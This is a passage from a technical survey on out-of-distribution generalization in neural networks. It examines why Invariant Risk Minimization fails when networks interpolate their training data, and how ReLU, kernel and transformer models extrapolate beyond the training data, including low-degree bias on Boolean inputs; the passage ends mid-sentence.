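They start from a network that learns to tell cows from camels by looking at the landscape, because most cows in its training pictures stand on grass. Suppose the pictures come from two countries, and cows stand on grass in 80% of the cow pictures from one and 90% from the other. The link between cows and grass varies, while the look of a cow does not. IRM treats each source of data as a separate environment $e$ with its own risk $R^e$. It looks for a representation $\Phi$ on which a single classifier $w$ is optimal in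 every training environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

This problem is hard to solve because each constraint contains a minimization of its own. The practical version, IRMv1, treats the whole network $f$ as the representation and uses multiplication by the number 1 as the classifier:

$$\min_f\ \sum_e\Big[R^e(f)+\lambda\,g_e(f)^2\Big],\qquad g_e(f)=\frac{d}{dw}R^e(w f)\Big|_{w=1}.$$

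If $g_e$ is not zero, making all outputs slightly larger or smaller would lower the risk in environment $e$. A network that relies on grass tends to be overconfident where grass is the weaker clue and underconfident where it is the stronger one, so no single output scale minimizes the risk in both countries.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. They labelled each image by whether its digit is above 4, then flipped the label at random for a quarter of the images. Colour agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment, while IRMv1 reached 70.8% and 66.9%. The expected accuracy of a classifier that ignores colour is at most 75%. However, the comparison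 favours IRMv1. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that IRMv1's settings were chosen partly for their performance in the test environment, while those for ordinary training were arbitrary.

### An exact fit makes the penalty zero

With squared loss and $n_e$ training examples in environment $e$, the derivative is

$$g_e(f)=\frac1{n_e}\sum_{i=1}^{n_e}\bigl(f(x_i)-y_i\bigr)\,f(x_i).$$

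An interpolator has $f(x_i)=y_i$ for every example, so the loss and the penalty are both zero in every environment, for any value of $\lambda$. This is true whether the network recognizes cows by their shape, by the grass or by memorizing each picture. All interpolators are therefore global minima of IRMv1, and which one training finds depends on the network's inductive bias. Adding environments does not help, because an interpolator fits those as well.

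In a linear model trained by gradient descent from zero weights, the IRM penalty cannot change which interpolator training finds. The gradients of the penalty and the loss are both weighted sums of the training inputs, so if training reaches zero error, it ends at the minimum-L2 interpolator with or without the penalty. A network that stays in the lazy regime behaves in nearly the same way. If a network learns features, however, the penalty can influence which ones develop before the network fits the training data exactly.

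Reaching zero error is not certain, because the penalty is also zero when every output is zero. The two-input example with $x_2=2x_1$ and $y=x_1$ shows the effect. Starting from zero, the weights are always a multiple $c$ of $(1/5,2/5)$, so each training output is $c$ times its label. If the squared labels average 1 in each environment, each environment contributes

$$\tfrac12(1-c)^2+\lambda\,c^2(1-c)^2.$$

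For $\lambda\le4$ this falls steadily from $c=0$ to $c=1$, and training in small steps ends at $(1/5,2/5)$. For larger $\lambda$ it has a second minimum near $c=0$. With $\lambda=100$, training stops there, at $c\approx0.005$, when the model has learned almost nothing.

Logistic loss needs separate treatment, because it never reaches zero. Writing $m_i=y_if(x_i)$ for the margins, the derivative is

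$$g_e(f)=-\frac1{n_e}\sum_i\frac{m_i}{1+e^{m_i}}.$$

If the network classifies every training example correctly, all the fractions are positive, so the penalty is positive too, but it tends to zero as the margins grow. When all margins equal $m$, the ratio of penalty to loss is about $\lambda m^2e^{-m}$. For $\lambda=10{,}000$, that is 45 at a margin of 10 and 0.008 at a margin of 20. Margins grow slowly under logistic loss, so the penalty can influence training for a long time, but reducing it at this stage has little to do with invariance. In a classifier that makes mistakes, positive and negative terms can cancel, and whether they cancel in every environment carries information about which features are stable. Once all the terms have the same sign, the network can reduce the penalty by scaling up its outputs, whatever features it uses.

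Arjovsky and colleagues partly anticipated the problem in the dialogue that ends their paper. Two students note that SGD prefers low-capacity solutions among those with zero training error, and that spurious correlations are often the simpler ones. One suggests that invariance-based methods could correct this preference. But with squared loss, the IRMv1 penalty is zero for every exact fit, so it cannot favor one over another. Scarce data can cause a similar failure. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) found that with too few examples per environment, IRMv1 can bring its penalty close to zero without making the predictor invariant.

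### How many environments a linear predictor needs

The guarantees for IRM assume unlimited data from each environment. The linear regression theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues covers $d$ observed inputs that mix stable and unstable variables. If one predictor on top of a linear representation of rank $r$ is optimal in more than $d-r+d/r$ sufficiently varied training environments, it is optimal in all environments. For $d=100$ and $r=10$, the theorem requires more than 100 training environments. They note that this requirement is pessimistic, since two environments were enough on Colored MNIST. They could not prove an equivalent result for non-linear representations.

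In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) found a sharper threshold for classification. In their model, some Gaussian features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while the means of $d_e$ others change between environments. With more than $d_e$ training environments, and apart from degenerate cases, any linear representation that satisfies the IRM constraint with a nonzero classifier ignores the changing features. With $d_e$ or fewer environments and linearly independent means, some representation that uses the changing features also satisfies the constraint and has a lower training risk than one that ignores them.

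For example, suppose two features have unit variance, and their means, multiplied by the label, are $(3,1)$ in one training environment and $(1,3)$ in another. Each feature's mean changes, but their sum has mean 4 in both environments, so the same weight on the sum is optimal in both. In a test environment with means $(-3,-1)$, the sum has mean $-4$, so a predictor using that weight usually gets the label wrong. A third training environment with means $(1,1)$ would show that the sum is not invariant, because its mean there is 2.

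These theorems show which predictors satisfy the exact constraint. They do not apply to a network that fits every example in a finite training set exactly, because such a network satisfies the constraint on its training data no matter how many environments there are.

### Non-linear predictors that satisfy the objective

Even with unlimited data, the practical penalty can permit the wrong predictor. Kamath and colleagues reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$. The digit bit $x_1$ disagrees with the label with probability $\alpha$ everywhere, and the colour bit $x_2$ disagrees with probability $\beta_e$. For a predictor $ax_1+bx_2$ under squared loss, with $r=1-2\alpha$ and $\rho_e=1-2\beta_e$,

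$$g_e=a^2+b^2-ar+b\rho_e(2ar-1).$$

This is zero at two different values of $\rho_e$ only if $b(2ar-1)=0$ and $a^2+b^2=ar$. If $b=0$, the solutions are the zero predictor and the desired predictor $rx_1$. Otherwise $a=1/(2r)$ and $b^2=\frac12-\frac1{4r^2}$, which gives a solution that uses colour whenever $\alpha$ is below about 0.146. The original Colored MNIST has $\alpha=0.25$, so it has no such solution.

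When $\alpha=0.1$ and the colour error rates in training are 0.2 and 0.25, IRMv1 with a very large $\lambda$ selects a predictor that uses colour, because that predictor has the lowest training loss of those with zero penalty. The table gives the results when colour is wrong 90% of the time at test.

| Predictor | Output for $x_1=1,\ x_2=1$ | Output for $x_1=1,\ x_2=-1$ | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
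| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large $\lambda$ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Zero predictor | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

More training environments with colour error rates below 0.28 would not change the choice. The choice harms only confidence, because the first three predictors all follow the digit and make the same binary predictions.

When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on the corresponding images, IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training, although the calculation predicts it should do worse. The predicted failure became clearer with an architecture that processed digit and colour separately. So the optimum of the objective did not determine what the first network would learn, even in a problem with only two relevant bits.

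Sampling noise causes the opposite difficulty in such a small model. Kamath and colleagues imitated finite samples by changing the error rates by at most 0.005, with $\alpha=0.25$ and three environments. The only predictor they then obtained from the exact IRMv1 constraint was the zero predictor. A function of two bits has only four outputs to adjust and cannot memorize thousands of examples, whereas an overparameterized network can satisfy the same constraint in many ways.

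Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a more extreme failure for non-linear representations. They draw a ball around the mean of the changing features for each training environment and label, large enough to contain nearly all the training data. Inside the balls, their predictor uses only the invariant features. Outside, it uses everything, as ordinary training would. When all the changing features have unit variance, the fraction of training data outside the balls is at most

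$$p_\epsilon=\exp\!\left(-\frac{d_e\min\{\epsilon-1,(\epsilon-1)^2\}}{8}\right),$$

where $\epsilon>1$ sets the size of the balls, and the penalty is of order $p_\epsilon^2$ times a factor that depends on the dimension and the means. For $d_e=100$ and $\epsilon=2$, $p_\epsilon$ is about four in a million. If a test environment is far enough from all the balls, the predictor agrees with ordinary training on nearly every test input. For two training environments in this example, a distance of about 34 standard deviations guarantees agreement on 98% of inputs. If the changing features are also reversed strongly enough, almost every prediction is wrong.

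The theorem shows that a nearly perfect value of the objective does not guarantee invariance away from the training data. It does not establish whether SGD would find a function that switches rules at the edge of a ball, and the construction was not designed to resemble a trained network. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM fundamentally does not improve on ordinary training in this setting. That conclusion seems too strong, because the theorem shows only that one bad predictor exists.

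### Bounds that apply to any algorithm

Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, ask instead when stability in the training environments implies stability elsewhere. They define the variation of a feature $\phi$ over a set of environments $\mathcal E$ as the largest change in its distribution within a class:

$$\mathcal V(\phi,\mathcal E)=\max_y\sup_{e,e'\in\mathcal E}\rho\bigl(P(\phi^e\mid y),P(\phi^{e'}\mid y)\bigr),$$

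where $\rho$ is a distance between distributions. A feature's informativeness measures how far apart its distributions for different labels remain, averaged over pairs of labels and taking the worst environment for each pair. A problem is learnable if there is an increasing function $s$, tending to zero at zero, such that every sufficiently informative feature satisfies

$$\mathcal V(\phi,\mathcal E_{\text{all}})\le s\bigl(\mathcal V(\phi,\mathcal E_{\text{train}})\bigr).$$

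For a network with a linear last layer, let $\mathcal V$ be the largest training variation of any normalized combination of its features. The worst loss over all environments then exceeds the worst loss over the training environments by at most a constant times $s(\mathcal V)$. A lower bound of the same form holds for some problems.

The upper bound holds for a classifier from any learning algorithm, so we can use it to assess a network once we know the variation of its features, but it does not predict what variation SGD will produce. We cannot safely estimate that variation from memorized examples either. If a network outputs the exact label on every training example, its output has the same distribution within each class in every environment, so the variation measured on the training set is zero even if it would be large on new examples. The function $s$ is also unknown in practice, because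 it depends on the unseen environments.

The idea still has some practical value. Ye and colleagues trained 200 image networks for each choice of unseen environment and selected those with high validation accuracy and low variation. On three standard image collections, this gave higher average OOD accuracy than selecting by validation accuracy alone, with increases from 84.9% to 86.6% on PACS, 67.1% to 68.1% on OfficeHome and 75.7% to 76.3% on VLCS. *HYPO* (2024) uses the same bounds to argue for reducing variation within each class.

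### Comparisons with ordinary training

A large comparison cast doubt on whether invariance penalties and related methods outperform ordinary training in practice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built DomainBed, a test suite with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three ways of selecting a model, for *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They found that carefully implemented ordinary training matched the state of the art across all the datasets. According to Ye and colleagues, the comparison involved more than 45,900 trained models, and no specialized method beat ordinary training by a significant margin under the usual selection rules. *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) reports that the released code and seeds produce different settings from those used for the published results, so others cannot reproduce the numbers exactly.

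We would expect this outcome from the interpolation argument, but it has other possible explanations. Ye and colleagues attribute it to model selection by validation accuracy in the training environments, which favours ordinary training because it rewards spurious features that work there. Separating the explanations would require tracking the training fit and the penalty together.

Results with the IRMv1 penalty can also depend heavily on the optimization method. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) compared a penalty method with an augmented Lagrangian method for optimizing IRMv1. On a synthetic classification task, the penalty method ended with a loss of 0.69 in both training and testing, which is the logistic loss of a network that always outputs zero. The augmented Lagrangian method ended with a training loss of 0.40 and a test loss of 0.51.

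### Which features a small network learns

In *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023) included the training process in the theory by studying a two-layer convolutional network with a fixed output layer. Each input has one patch containing an invariant feature and a spurious feature, which disagree with the label at different rates, and another patch containing only noise. Each hidden unit's weights can then be split into responses to the two features and to the noise, and they tracked how each response grows.

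Under ordinary training with a linear activation, the network learns both the invariant and the spurious feature at once. If the spurious feature has the stronger average correlation with the label, the network's response to it grows faster at every step. A network that relies on the spurious feature may therefore still have learned the invariant one. A separate analysis covers non-linear activations.

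By contrast, when training starts from random initial weights with a heavy IRMv1 penalty, the derivatives $g_e$ shrink towards zero, but so do the learned amounts of both features, much as the weights became stuck near zero in the two-input example. The proof relies on small initial weights, weak noise and a kernel computed at the initial weights, so even this analysis of feature learning uses part of the linearized theory.

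Starting IRMv1 after ordinary training changes the outcome. If the network has learned both features well and their responses have settled, the next IRMv1 step strengthens the invariant feature and weakens the spurious one. If it has learned the spurious feature but hardly any of the invariant one, the next step weakens the invariant feature further. Both results concern a single step with a linear activation, and both assume that the response to noise is still as small as at the start, which means that the network has not memorized its examples. They therefore describe training before interpolation, while the penalty is still nonzero.

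Chen and colleagues then developed FeAT, a method for learning more features before applying a penalty such as IRMv1. It repeatedly splits the training set into examples the network classifies correctly and examples it gets wrong, trains on the hardest of the misclassified groups, and preserves performance on the rest. On the original Colored MNIST, IRMv1 reached 59.8% test accuracy on frozen features from ordinary training and 70.6% on those from FeAT, compared with 72.0% for an oracle. On a version where the digit is a stronger clue than the color, the corresponding accuracies were 73.8%, 82.3% and 86.6%.

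They also tested it on WILDS, a benchmark of more realistic distribution shifts. The first column of results is for ordinary training alone, and the other two are for IRMv1 after each kind of pre-training.

| Dataset and measure | Ordinary training | IRMv1 after ordinary pre-training | IRMv1 after FeAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, average accuracy | 74.3% | 75.7% | 78.0% |
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | 55.5% | 68.8% | 70.3% |
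| FMoW, worst-group accuracy | 33.6% | 33.5% | 34.0% |
| iWildCam, macro F1 score | 28.2 | 28.8 | 29.7 |
| Amazon, 10th-percentile accuracy | 51.1% | 52.0% | 52.9% |
| RxRx1, average accuracy | 30.2% | 30.1% | 30.0% |

IRMv1 gives a large gain only on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, and FeAT reached 68.1% there without any invariance penalty. The differences on Camelyon17 are smaller than the variation between ordinary training runs. Better starting features seem to account for at least as much of the improvement as the penalty does.

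### Keeping the penalty informative

IRMv1 can still be useful when the network does not fit every training example. Early stopping or a sufficiently strong L2 penalty leaves errors on the training set, so the derivatives $g_e$ can differ between environments and reveal an unstable feature. The success on Colored MNIST is consistent with this. A quarter of the labels were flipped at random, and the training accuracy of 70.8% shows that the network had not memorized them. Freezing a good representation has a similar effect if it has far fewer features than there are training examples, since a linear classifier on top usually cannot fit noisy labels exactly.

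Each of these remedies requires choosing when to stop training, a choice the IRM objective was meant to make unnecessary. If training stops too early, the invariant feature may still be too weak for the penalty to strengthen. If it stops too late, the network may have memorized the examples that would have revealed the shortcut. Chen and colleagues found that the stopping point can matter greatly in FeAT too. On Colored MNIST, training accuracy was 71.9% and OOD accuracy 70.6% after the second round. After a third round, training accuracy rose to 84.9% and OOD accuracy fell to 10.1%. They recommend checking whether performance on previously learned examples falls, which signaled the problem here without any test data.

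Clean labels make the task harder. In Waterbirds, the bird alone determines the label, so an ideal invariant predictor fits the training set exactly. A network that memorizes the birds on unusual backgrounds also fits it exactly, and IRMv1 with squared loss gives both a penalty of zero. Stopping early can help only if the network's remaining errors differ between environments, and the link between bird and background must vary across the training environments.

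## Predictions for inputs outside the training range

In Waterbirds, every kind of bird and every kind of scene appears in training, and only the proportions change at test time. Other test inputs, such as numbers larger than any in the training set or combinations of switch settings that never occurred in training, lie further from the training data. A network still gives an output for these inputs, but no training example can be used to check it. To predict that output, we have to work out how the architecture and the training extend the learned function beyond the training data.

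### Straight lines beyond the data

A ReLU network with one hidden layer computes

$$f(x)=c+\sum_k a_k\max\bigl(0,\ \langle w_k,x\rangle+b_k\bigr).$$

Inputs along a ray from the origin have the form $x=tv$, with a fixed direction $v$ and growing $t$. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, let unit $k$ have input weights $w_k$, bias $b_k$ and output weight $a_k$. Each unit switches on or off at most once along the ray, at $t=-b_k/\langle w_k,v\rangle$. After the last switch, the output is a straight line in $t$, whose slope is the sum of $a_k\langle w_k,v\rangle$ over the units that remain on. The output of a deeper ReLU network also ends in a straight line, because any finite ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces.

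The architecture ensures that predictions eventually follow a straight line as inputs move away from the training data, but the line's slope and the distance at which it begins depend on training. For example, we could add a hidden unit that switches on ten times as far out as the furthest training input, and give it any output weight, without changing any prediction on the training data.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, worked out what training does in the NTK regime, where the network is infinitely wide and its kernel stays fixed. For a two-layer ReLU network and squared loss, they proved that every direction $v$ has a slope $\beta_v$ such that

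$$\left|\frac{f((t+h)v)-f(tv)}{h}-\beta_v\right|<\epsilon$$

for any step $h>0$, once $t$ is of order $1/\epsilon$. The error in the slope thus shrinks like $1/t$. The reason lies in the kernel's features. Each random hidden unit contributes features that are linear in the input while the unit is on and zero while it is off. Far out on a ray, only units whose weights are almost at right angles to $v$ can still switch, and their share of all units falls like $1/t$.

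The kernel theory also described the finite networks in their experiments well, even though the experiments went beyond the theorem's assumptions. They trained ReLU networks of various depths and widths, with various learning rates and batch sizes, and fitted straight lines to the outputs outside the training range. The lines always accounted for more than 99% of the variation, so the outputs became linear just outside that range. The networks therefore failed to extrapolate a quadratic function, a sum of cosines and a sum of square roots. With suitable settings, they did extrapolate the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which is linear along every ray from the origin.

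### Directions that training has to cover

A ReLU network can get the slope along a ray wrong even when the target is linear. For example, suppose a network with a single input and no bias terms is trained in the NTK regime, from an initial output of zero, on only positive inputs with $y=x$. No hidden unit is active at both a positive and a negative input, so the kernel between them is zero and training never changes the output at negative inputs. At $x=-1$ the network outputs 0, while a linear model fitted to the same data correctly outputs $-1$.

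Xu and colleagues proved that training examples on both sides of the origin remove this problem. In $d$ dimensions, a training set that contains $d$ mutually orthogonal inputs and their negatives makes the network equal to the linear target everywhere. They also proved a more practical version, in which the network converges to the linear target as the number of examples grows if the training distribution covers a connected region with a point in every direction from the origin. A linear model needs only enough examples to span the input space, so the condition for the network is stricter. In experiments, holding one input constant or restricting some inputs to one sign made the extrapolation error much larger.

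Spurious correlations may do harm partly because they leave some directions in feature space without training data, as when camels appear only in deserts. However, the theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so it does not predict which mistake a network will make when the training data don't cover a direction.

Networks with other activations extrapolate differently. Networks with the S-shaped tanh activation extrapolated a tanh target if the training range was wide enough, but they did not extrapolate other functions. Two-layer networks with a quadratic activation extrapolated quadratic targets, but four-layer ones did not, because the extra layers produce higher-degree polynomials.

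Building the right non-linear step into the architecture can also help. A shortest-path algorithm repeatedly adds edge lengths to known distances and takes the minimum. If a graph neural network, which passes information between neighbouring nodes, has the minimum built in, its trained parts need to learn only the addition, which is linear. Xu and colleagues proved the benefit of such a design in a simplified case, and found that suitably designed networks predicted well on graphs with unseen sizes and edge weights.

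### The position of the origin

The theorem about rays places the test point far from the origin. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, instead keeps the test point near the origin and moves all training inputs a distance $t$ away in one direction. As $t$ grows, the prediction of a two-layer ReLU network in the NTK regime becomes quadratic near the origin. Its directional derivatives beyond the second all vanish, but the second generally does not.

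Shifting all inputs changes the neural tangent kernel (NTK), although rotating them about the origin does not, so predictions depend on where the data lie relative to the origin as well as on the distance between test and training data. Many hidden units switch on or off near the origin, so even a small movement there changes which units are active, whereas hardly any switch far out along a ray from the origin.

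Kim's result is purely theoretical and concerns an extreme limit. In that limit, the leading part of the kernel no longer distinguishes the training inputs, so the kernel matrix has no inverse. Kim therefore adds a small regularization term and lets it go to zero. Still, the result suggests that shifting the input coordinates can change how a network extrapolates, even though the shift leaves the task unchanged.

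### Average error under a known shift

The shape of a function outside the data does not by itself determine how large its errors will be. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) derived a formula for the expected squared error of kernel regression when training inputs come from a distribution $p$ and test inputs from another distribution $\tilde p$ (*Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*). The formula averages over training sets and applies to a single test distribution, unlike the worst-case OOD risk.

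They expand the target in the kernel's eigenfunctions $\phi_\rho$, which are uncorrelated and of unit size under $p$. Let $\bar a_\rho$ be the target's coefficient on $\phi_\rho$, and let $\eta_\rho$ be the eigenvalue, which sets how quickly the kernel learns that function. After $P$ examples, the average predictor still lacks the amount

$$v_\rho=\frac{\kappa}{P\eta_\rho+\kappa}\,\bar a_\rho$$

of each eigenfunction, where $\kappa$ is an effective regularization strength that follows from the kernel and the sample size. With label noise of variance $\varepsilon^2$, their formula can be rearranged as

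$$E=v^\top\mathcal O\,v+\frac{\gamma'}{1-\gamma}\bigl(\|v\|^2+\varepsilon^2\bigr),\qquad \mathcal O_{\rho\sigma}=\int\tilde p(x)\,\phi_\rho(x)\,\phi_\sigma(x)\,dx.$$

The first term is the error of the average predictor, and the second comes from variation between training sets. The numbers $\gamma$ and $\gamma'$ measure that variation under the training and test distributions. The test distribution enters only through the overlap matrix $\mathcal O$, which also determines $\gamma'$. Without a shift, $\mathcal O$ is the identity matrix.

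A shift raises the error when it moves test inputs to places where the unlearned part of the target is large, and it can reduce the error when it moves them elsewhere. Canatar and colleagues demonstrated both effects with 1,000 images of handwritten eights and nines. They adjusted the test probabilities of the images to make the predicted error as small or as large as possible, then measured the error of kernel regression and of a three-layer ReLU network with 2,000 units per hidden layer. The measured errors of both models closely matched the formula's predictions.

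If a linear model's training inputs do not vary in some direction, more data of the same kind cannot remove the resulting error. In the earlier two-input example, if $x_1$ sets the label, the minimum-L2 weights differ from the true weights by $(-0.8,\,0.4)$. If the two inputs are independent at test time, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected squared error is $0.64+0.16=0.8$.

With little data, though, leaving weak directions out of the training inputs can help. In one experiment, 60 of 120 input directions affected the target, and 40 of those accounted for nearly all of the effect. With fewer than 60 examples, training on inputs that varied only in the 40 strong directions gave a lower error than training on inputs that varied in all 60.

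Canatar and colleagues derived the formula with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, and they limit its use for neural networks to the kernel regime. Outside that regime, the earlier formula for how each training error changes the output at other inputs still holds at every moment of training, but its kernel changes as the network learns. Domingos showed that adding up these changes in output over training gives the trained network's output. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends this result to the expected output under SGD with small steps, though its assumptions exclude ReLU. The sum describes how each training example influenced the prediction, but we can't evaluate it without knowing which features the network learned.

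### Networks that favour a few input directions

Unlike a fixed kernel, a network that learns features can adapt to the directions on which the labels depend, and a small change to the architecture may encourage this. Parkinson, Ongie and Willett (2025), in *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index Models*, studied networks with several linear layers followed by one ReLU layer. The linear layers multiply into a single matrix $W$, so they add no new functions, but they change how large the weights must be to represent a given function.

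The cost of a function $f$ in their analysis is the smallest sum of squared weights with which the network can represent it, divided by the number of layers $L$ and leaving out the bias terms. Weight decay, the usual L2 penalty, favours functions of low cost. With $L-1$ linear layers, they showed that the cost is

$$R_L(f)=\inf_{W,a}\ \frac1L\|a\|_2^2+\frac{L-1}{L}\sum_k\sigma_k(W)^{2/(L-1)},$$

where $\sigma_k(W)$ are the singular values of $W$ and $a$ contains the output weights. For $L=2$ the exponent is 2, so two singular values of 1 contribute less than one of 1.5, with sums of 2 and 2.25. For $L=3$ the exponent is 1 and the order reverses, with sums of 2 and 1.5. As $L$ grows, every nonzero singular value contributes almost equally, and the cost approaches the number of input directions in which the function varies.

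An example with three training points shows how this affects predictions elsewhere. The function $|x_1|/\cos\varphi$ labels the origin 0 and the points $(\pm\cos\varphi,\ \sin\varphi)$ 1. When $\varphi$ is below 30 degrees, the lowest-cost two-layer network fits these points with one hidden unit pointing toward each outer point, so its output varies in both directions. At $(0,1)$ the network outputs $2\sin\varphi$, which is about 0.68 when $\varphi$ is 20 degrees, whereas the original function is 0 there. With enough linear layers, the lowest-cost fit varies in essentially one direction.

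This bias can favor a function that varies in too few directions. Parkinson and colleagues took 32 examples of a function that varies in two directions and has a two-layer cost of 2. They found a jagged function that fits the same examples but varies in only one direction, with a two-layer cost of about 288. In a sufficiently deep network, even this function would have a lower cost than the true one.

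These theorems concern the minimum parameter norm and don't cover gradient descent, so they don't establish that training reaches the function that minimizes this norm. Parkinson and colleagues tested that separately in experiments. They created target functions that varied along one, two or five directions in a 20-dimensional input space, and trained networks with weight decay on inputs whose coordinates lay between $-\frac12$ and $\frac12$. For the OOD test they drew each coordinate from between $-1$ and 1, so only about one test point in a million lay inside the training cube.

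Networks with added linear layers had lower errors both in and out of distribution, and with noisy labels they needed fewer examples to approach the lowest possible error. Their outputs varied much less along irrelevant directions, and the directions they relied on were closer to the true ones. No network relied on too few directions in the experiments, which used up to nine layers.

The targets in these tests had the structure that the architecture favours, so the results do not show that linear layers help in general. Extra ReLU layers had no such effect. The findings are compatible with straight-line extrapolation because a network with linear layers is still a ReLU network. The linear layers influence its slopes, which are close to zero along rays perpendicular to all the directions the network relies on.

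### Boolean inputs and the lowest degree

If each input is either $+1$ or $-1$, no ray leads away from the data, and the unseen inputs are combinations that training left out. Any function of such bits is a weighted sum of products of bits:

$$f(x)=\sum_T\hat f(T)\prod_{i\in T}x_i.$$

In *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when one bit $x_k$ equals 1 throughout training but varies at test time. On the training data, a product of bits that includes $x_k$ equals the same product without it. They proposed that many networks learn the product without $x_k$ because it has a lower degree, meaning it contains fewer bits.

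If a network is trained on $f(x)=x_1x_2$ using only inputs where $x_1=1$, the function $x_2$ fits all the training data and has the lowest possible degree. The function $\frac{1}{2}x_2+\frac{1}{2}x_1x_2$ also fits the data and has the smallest possible sum of squared coefficients.

| Input $(x_1,x_2)$ | In training? | Truth $x_1x_2$ | Lowest degree, $x_2$ | Equal split, $\frac12(x_2+x_1x_2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
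| (1, 1) | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | Yes | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | No | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | No | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The lowest-degree fit is right on every seen input and wrong on every withheld one. In general, Abbe and colleagues showed that if $g$ is the function obtained by replacing $x_k$ with 1 in the target, then

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\,(f-g)^2=\sum_{T\ni k}\hat f(T)^2.$$

The right-hand side is the Boolean influence of bit $k$. When $f$ takes only the values $\pm1$, the influence is the probability that flipping this bit changes the label. In the example, the influence is 1, the worst possible value.

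The equal split always outputs 0 on the withheld half of the inputs, so its error by the same measure is $\frac14$ for every target with values $\pm1$. A preference for low degree therefore does better whenever the withheld bit has influence below $\frac14$, and it recovers the target exactly if the target does not depend on that bit.

To test the hypothesis, Abbe and colleagues used a task in which three bits point to a window of other bits and the label is the majority vote in that window. They trained three architectures with SGD, holding one of these other bits constant at a time. The errors of a fully connected network and a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, were close to the constant bit's influence. The errors of an MLP-Mixer, an image architecture made of fully connected layers, followed the same pattern with an offset, and the model was less biased toward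 low-degree functions.

### Why some models prefer low degree

Ordinary linear regression does not have this preference. When $x_k$ always equals 1, its weight and the constant term have the same effect on every training output and receive the same updates. If both start near zero, each ends up fitting half of the constant part of the target. Abbe and colleagues' theorem for linear regression gives an error equal to the influence only when this constant part is zero.

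In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023), Abbe, Bengio and colleagues later proved a preference for low degree in three kinds of model. They define the min-degree interpolator as the unique function that fits all seen inputs with the smallest total squared weight on products of the highest degree, then the smallest on those of the next-highest degree, and so on.

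The broadest proof covers random features, a fixed-feature model of the lazy regime. It assumes that the target depends on a fixed number of bits, and it takes first the number of features and then the total number of bits $d$ to infinity. A typical random feature contains a product of $k$ bits with squared strength of order $d^{-k}$, so higher-degree products need larger output weights. If $x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ are separate features with squared strengths $1/d$ and $1/d^2$, the minimum-norm fit gives them coefficients of $d/(d+1)$ and $1/(d+1)$, or 0.94 and 0.06 for $d=15$. The fit favors the lower-degree feature because that feature is stronger, and the coefficients would be equal if the strengths were equal.

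The activation has to produce these unequal strengths. A purely quadratic activation gives single bits no advantage over products of two bits. ReLU satisfies only a weaker version of this condition, because it under-represents products of three, five and larger odd numbers of bits.

The other two proofs concern linear networks, where the only question is whether the constant term or the frozen bit accounts for the constant part of the target. Diagonal networks with at least two layers use the constant term if the initial weights are small enough. So do two-layer fully connected networks, under a further condition on how the initial weights are divided between the layers. At the start of training, the gradients of the other weights shrink with the initialization scale, but the gradient of the output bias does not. The output bias therefore fits the constant part before the frozen bit can contribute.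 Abbe and colleagues conjecture the same result for deeper linear networks. Low-degree bias appears in both the lazy and the rich regime, for different reasons.

The evidence for transformers is experimental. On three targets with 15 input bits, encoder-only transformers, in which every position can use information from every other, learned functions very close to the min-degree interpolator. One target was unchanged by cyclic shifts of its bits, and the transformer still learned the less symmetric function of lower degree. Very large learning rates weakened this preference for low degree, leaving more weight on high-degree products, as did training two-layer networks in the mean-field scaling, in which features change during training. Fully connected networks showed a weaker preference than transformers. When each position in a transformer could use information only from earlier ones, or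 when the target depended on many bits, the preference sometimes persisted and sometimes faded.

Fitting the training data with a low-degree function can also produce very large errors. If the target is the product of $k$ bits, each 1 or $-1$, and training excludes all inputs with more than $r$ values of $-1$, some function of degree at most $r$ fits all the training inputs. Abbe and colleagues proved that the min-degree interpolator then has a squared test error above $\binom{k-1}{r}^2$. For $k=15$ and $r=6$ this is about nine million, although the target is always 1 or $-1$. They offer this as an explanation of why networks that learn a task on short inputs often fail on longer ones. In their experiment, a fully connected network placed less weight on the full product and more on low-degree products as $r$ decreased.

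### What no training method can recover

A wrong prediction on a withheld input is not necessarily a fault of SGD. If every training input has $x_1=1$, the target functions $x_1x_2$ and $x_2$ give the same training data, so any method that extends one correctly to the withheld inputs would extend the other wrongly.

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, extended this point to noisy data. Suppose two possible processes differ by a root-mean-square amount $\epsilon_W$ within the training window, and we observe $n$ examples with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. For any procedure that tries to decide between the processes, the probability of a correct answer is, for at least one of them, no more than

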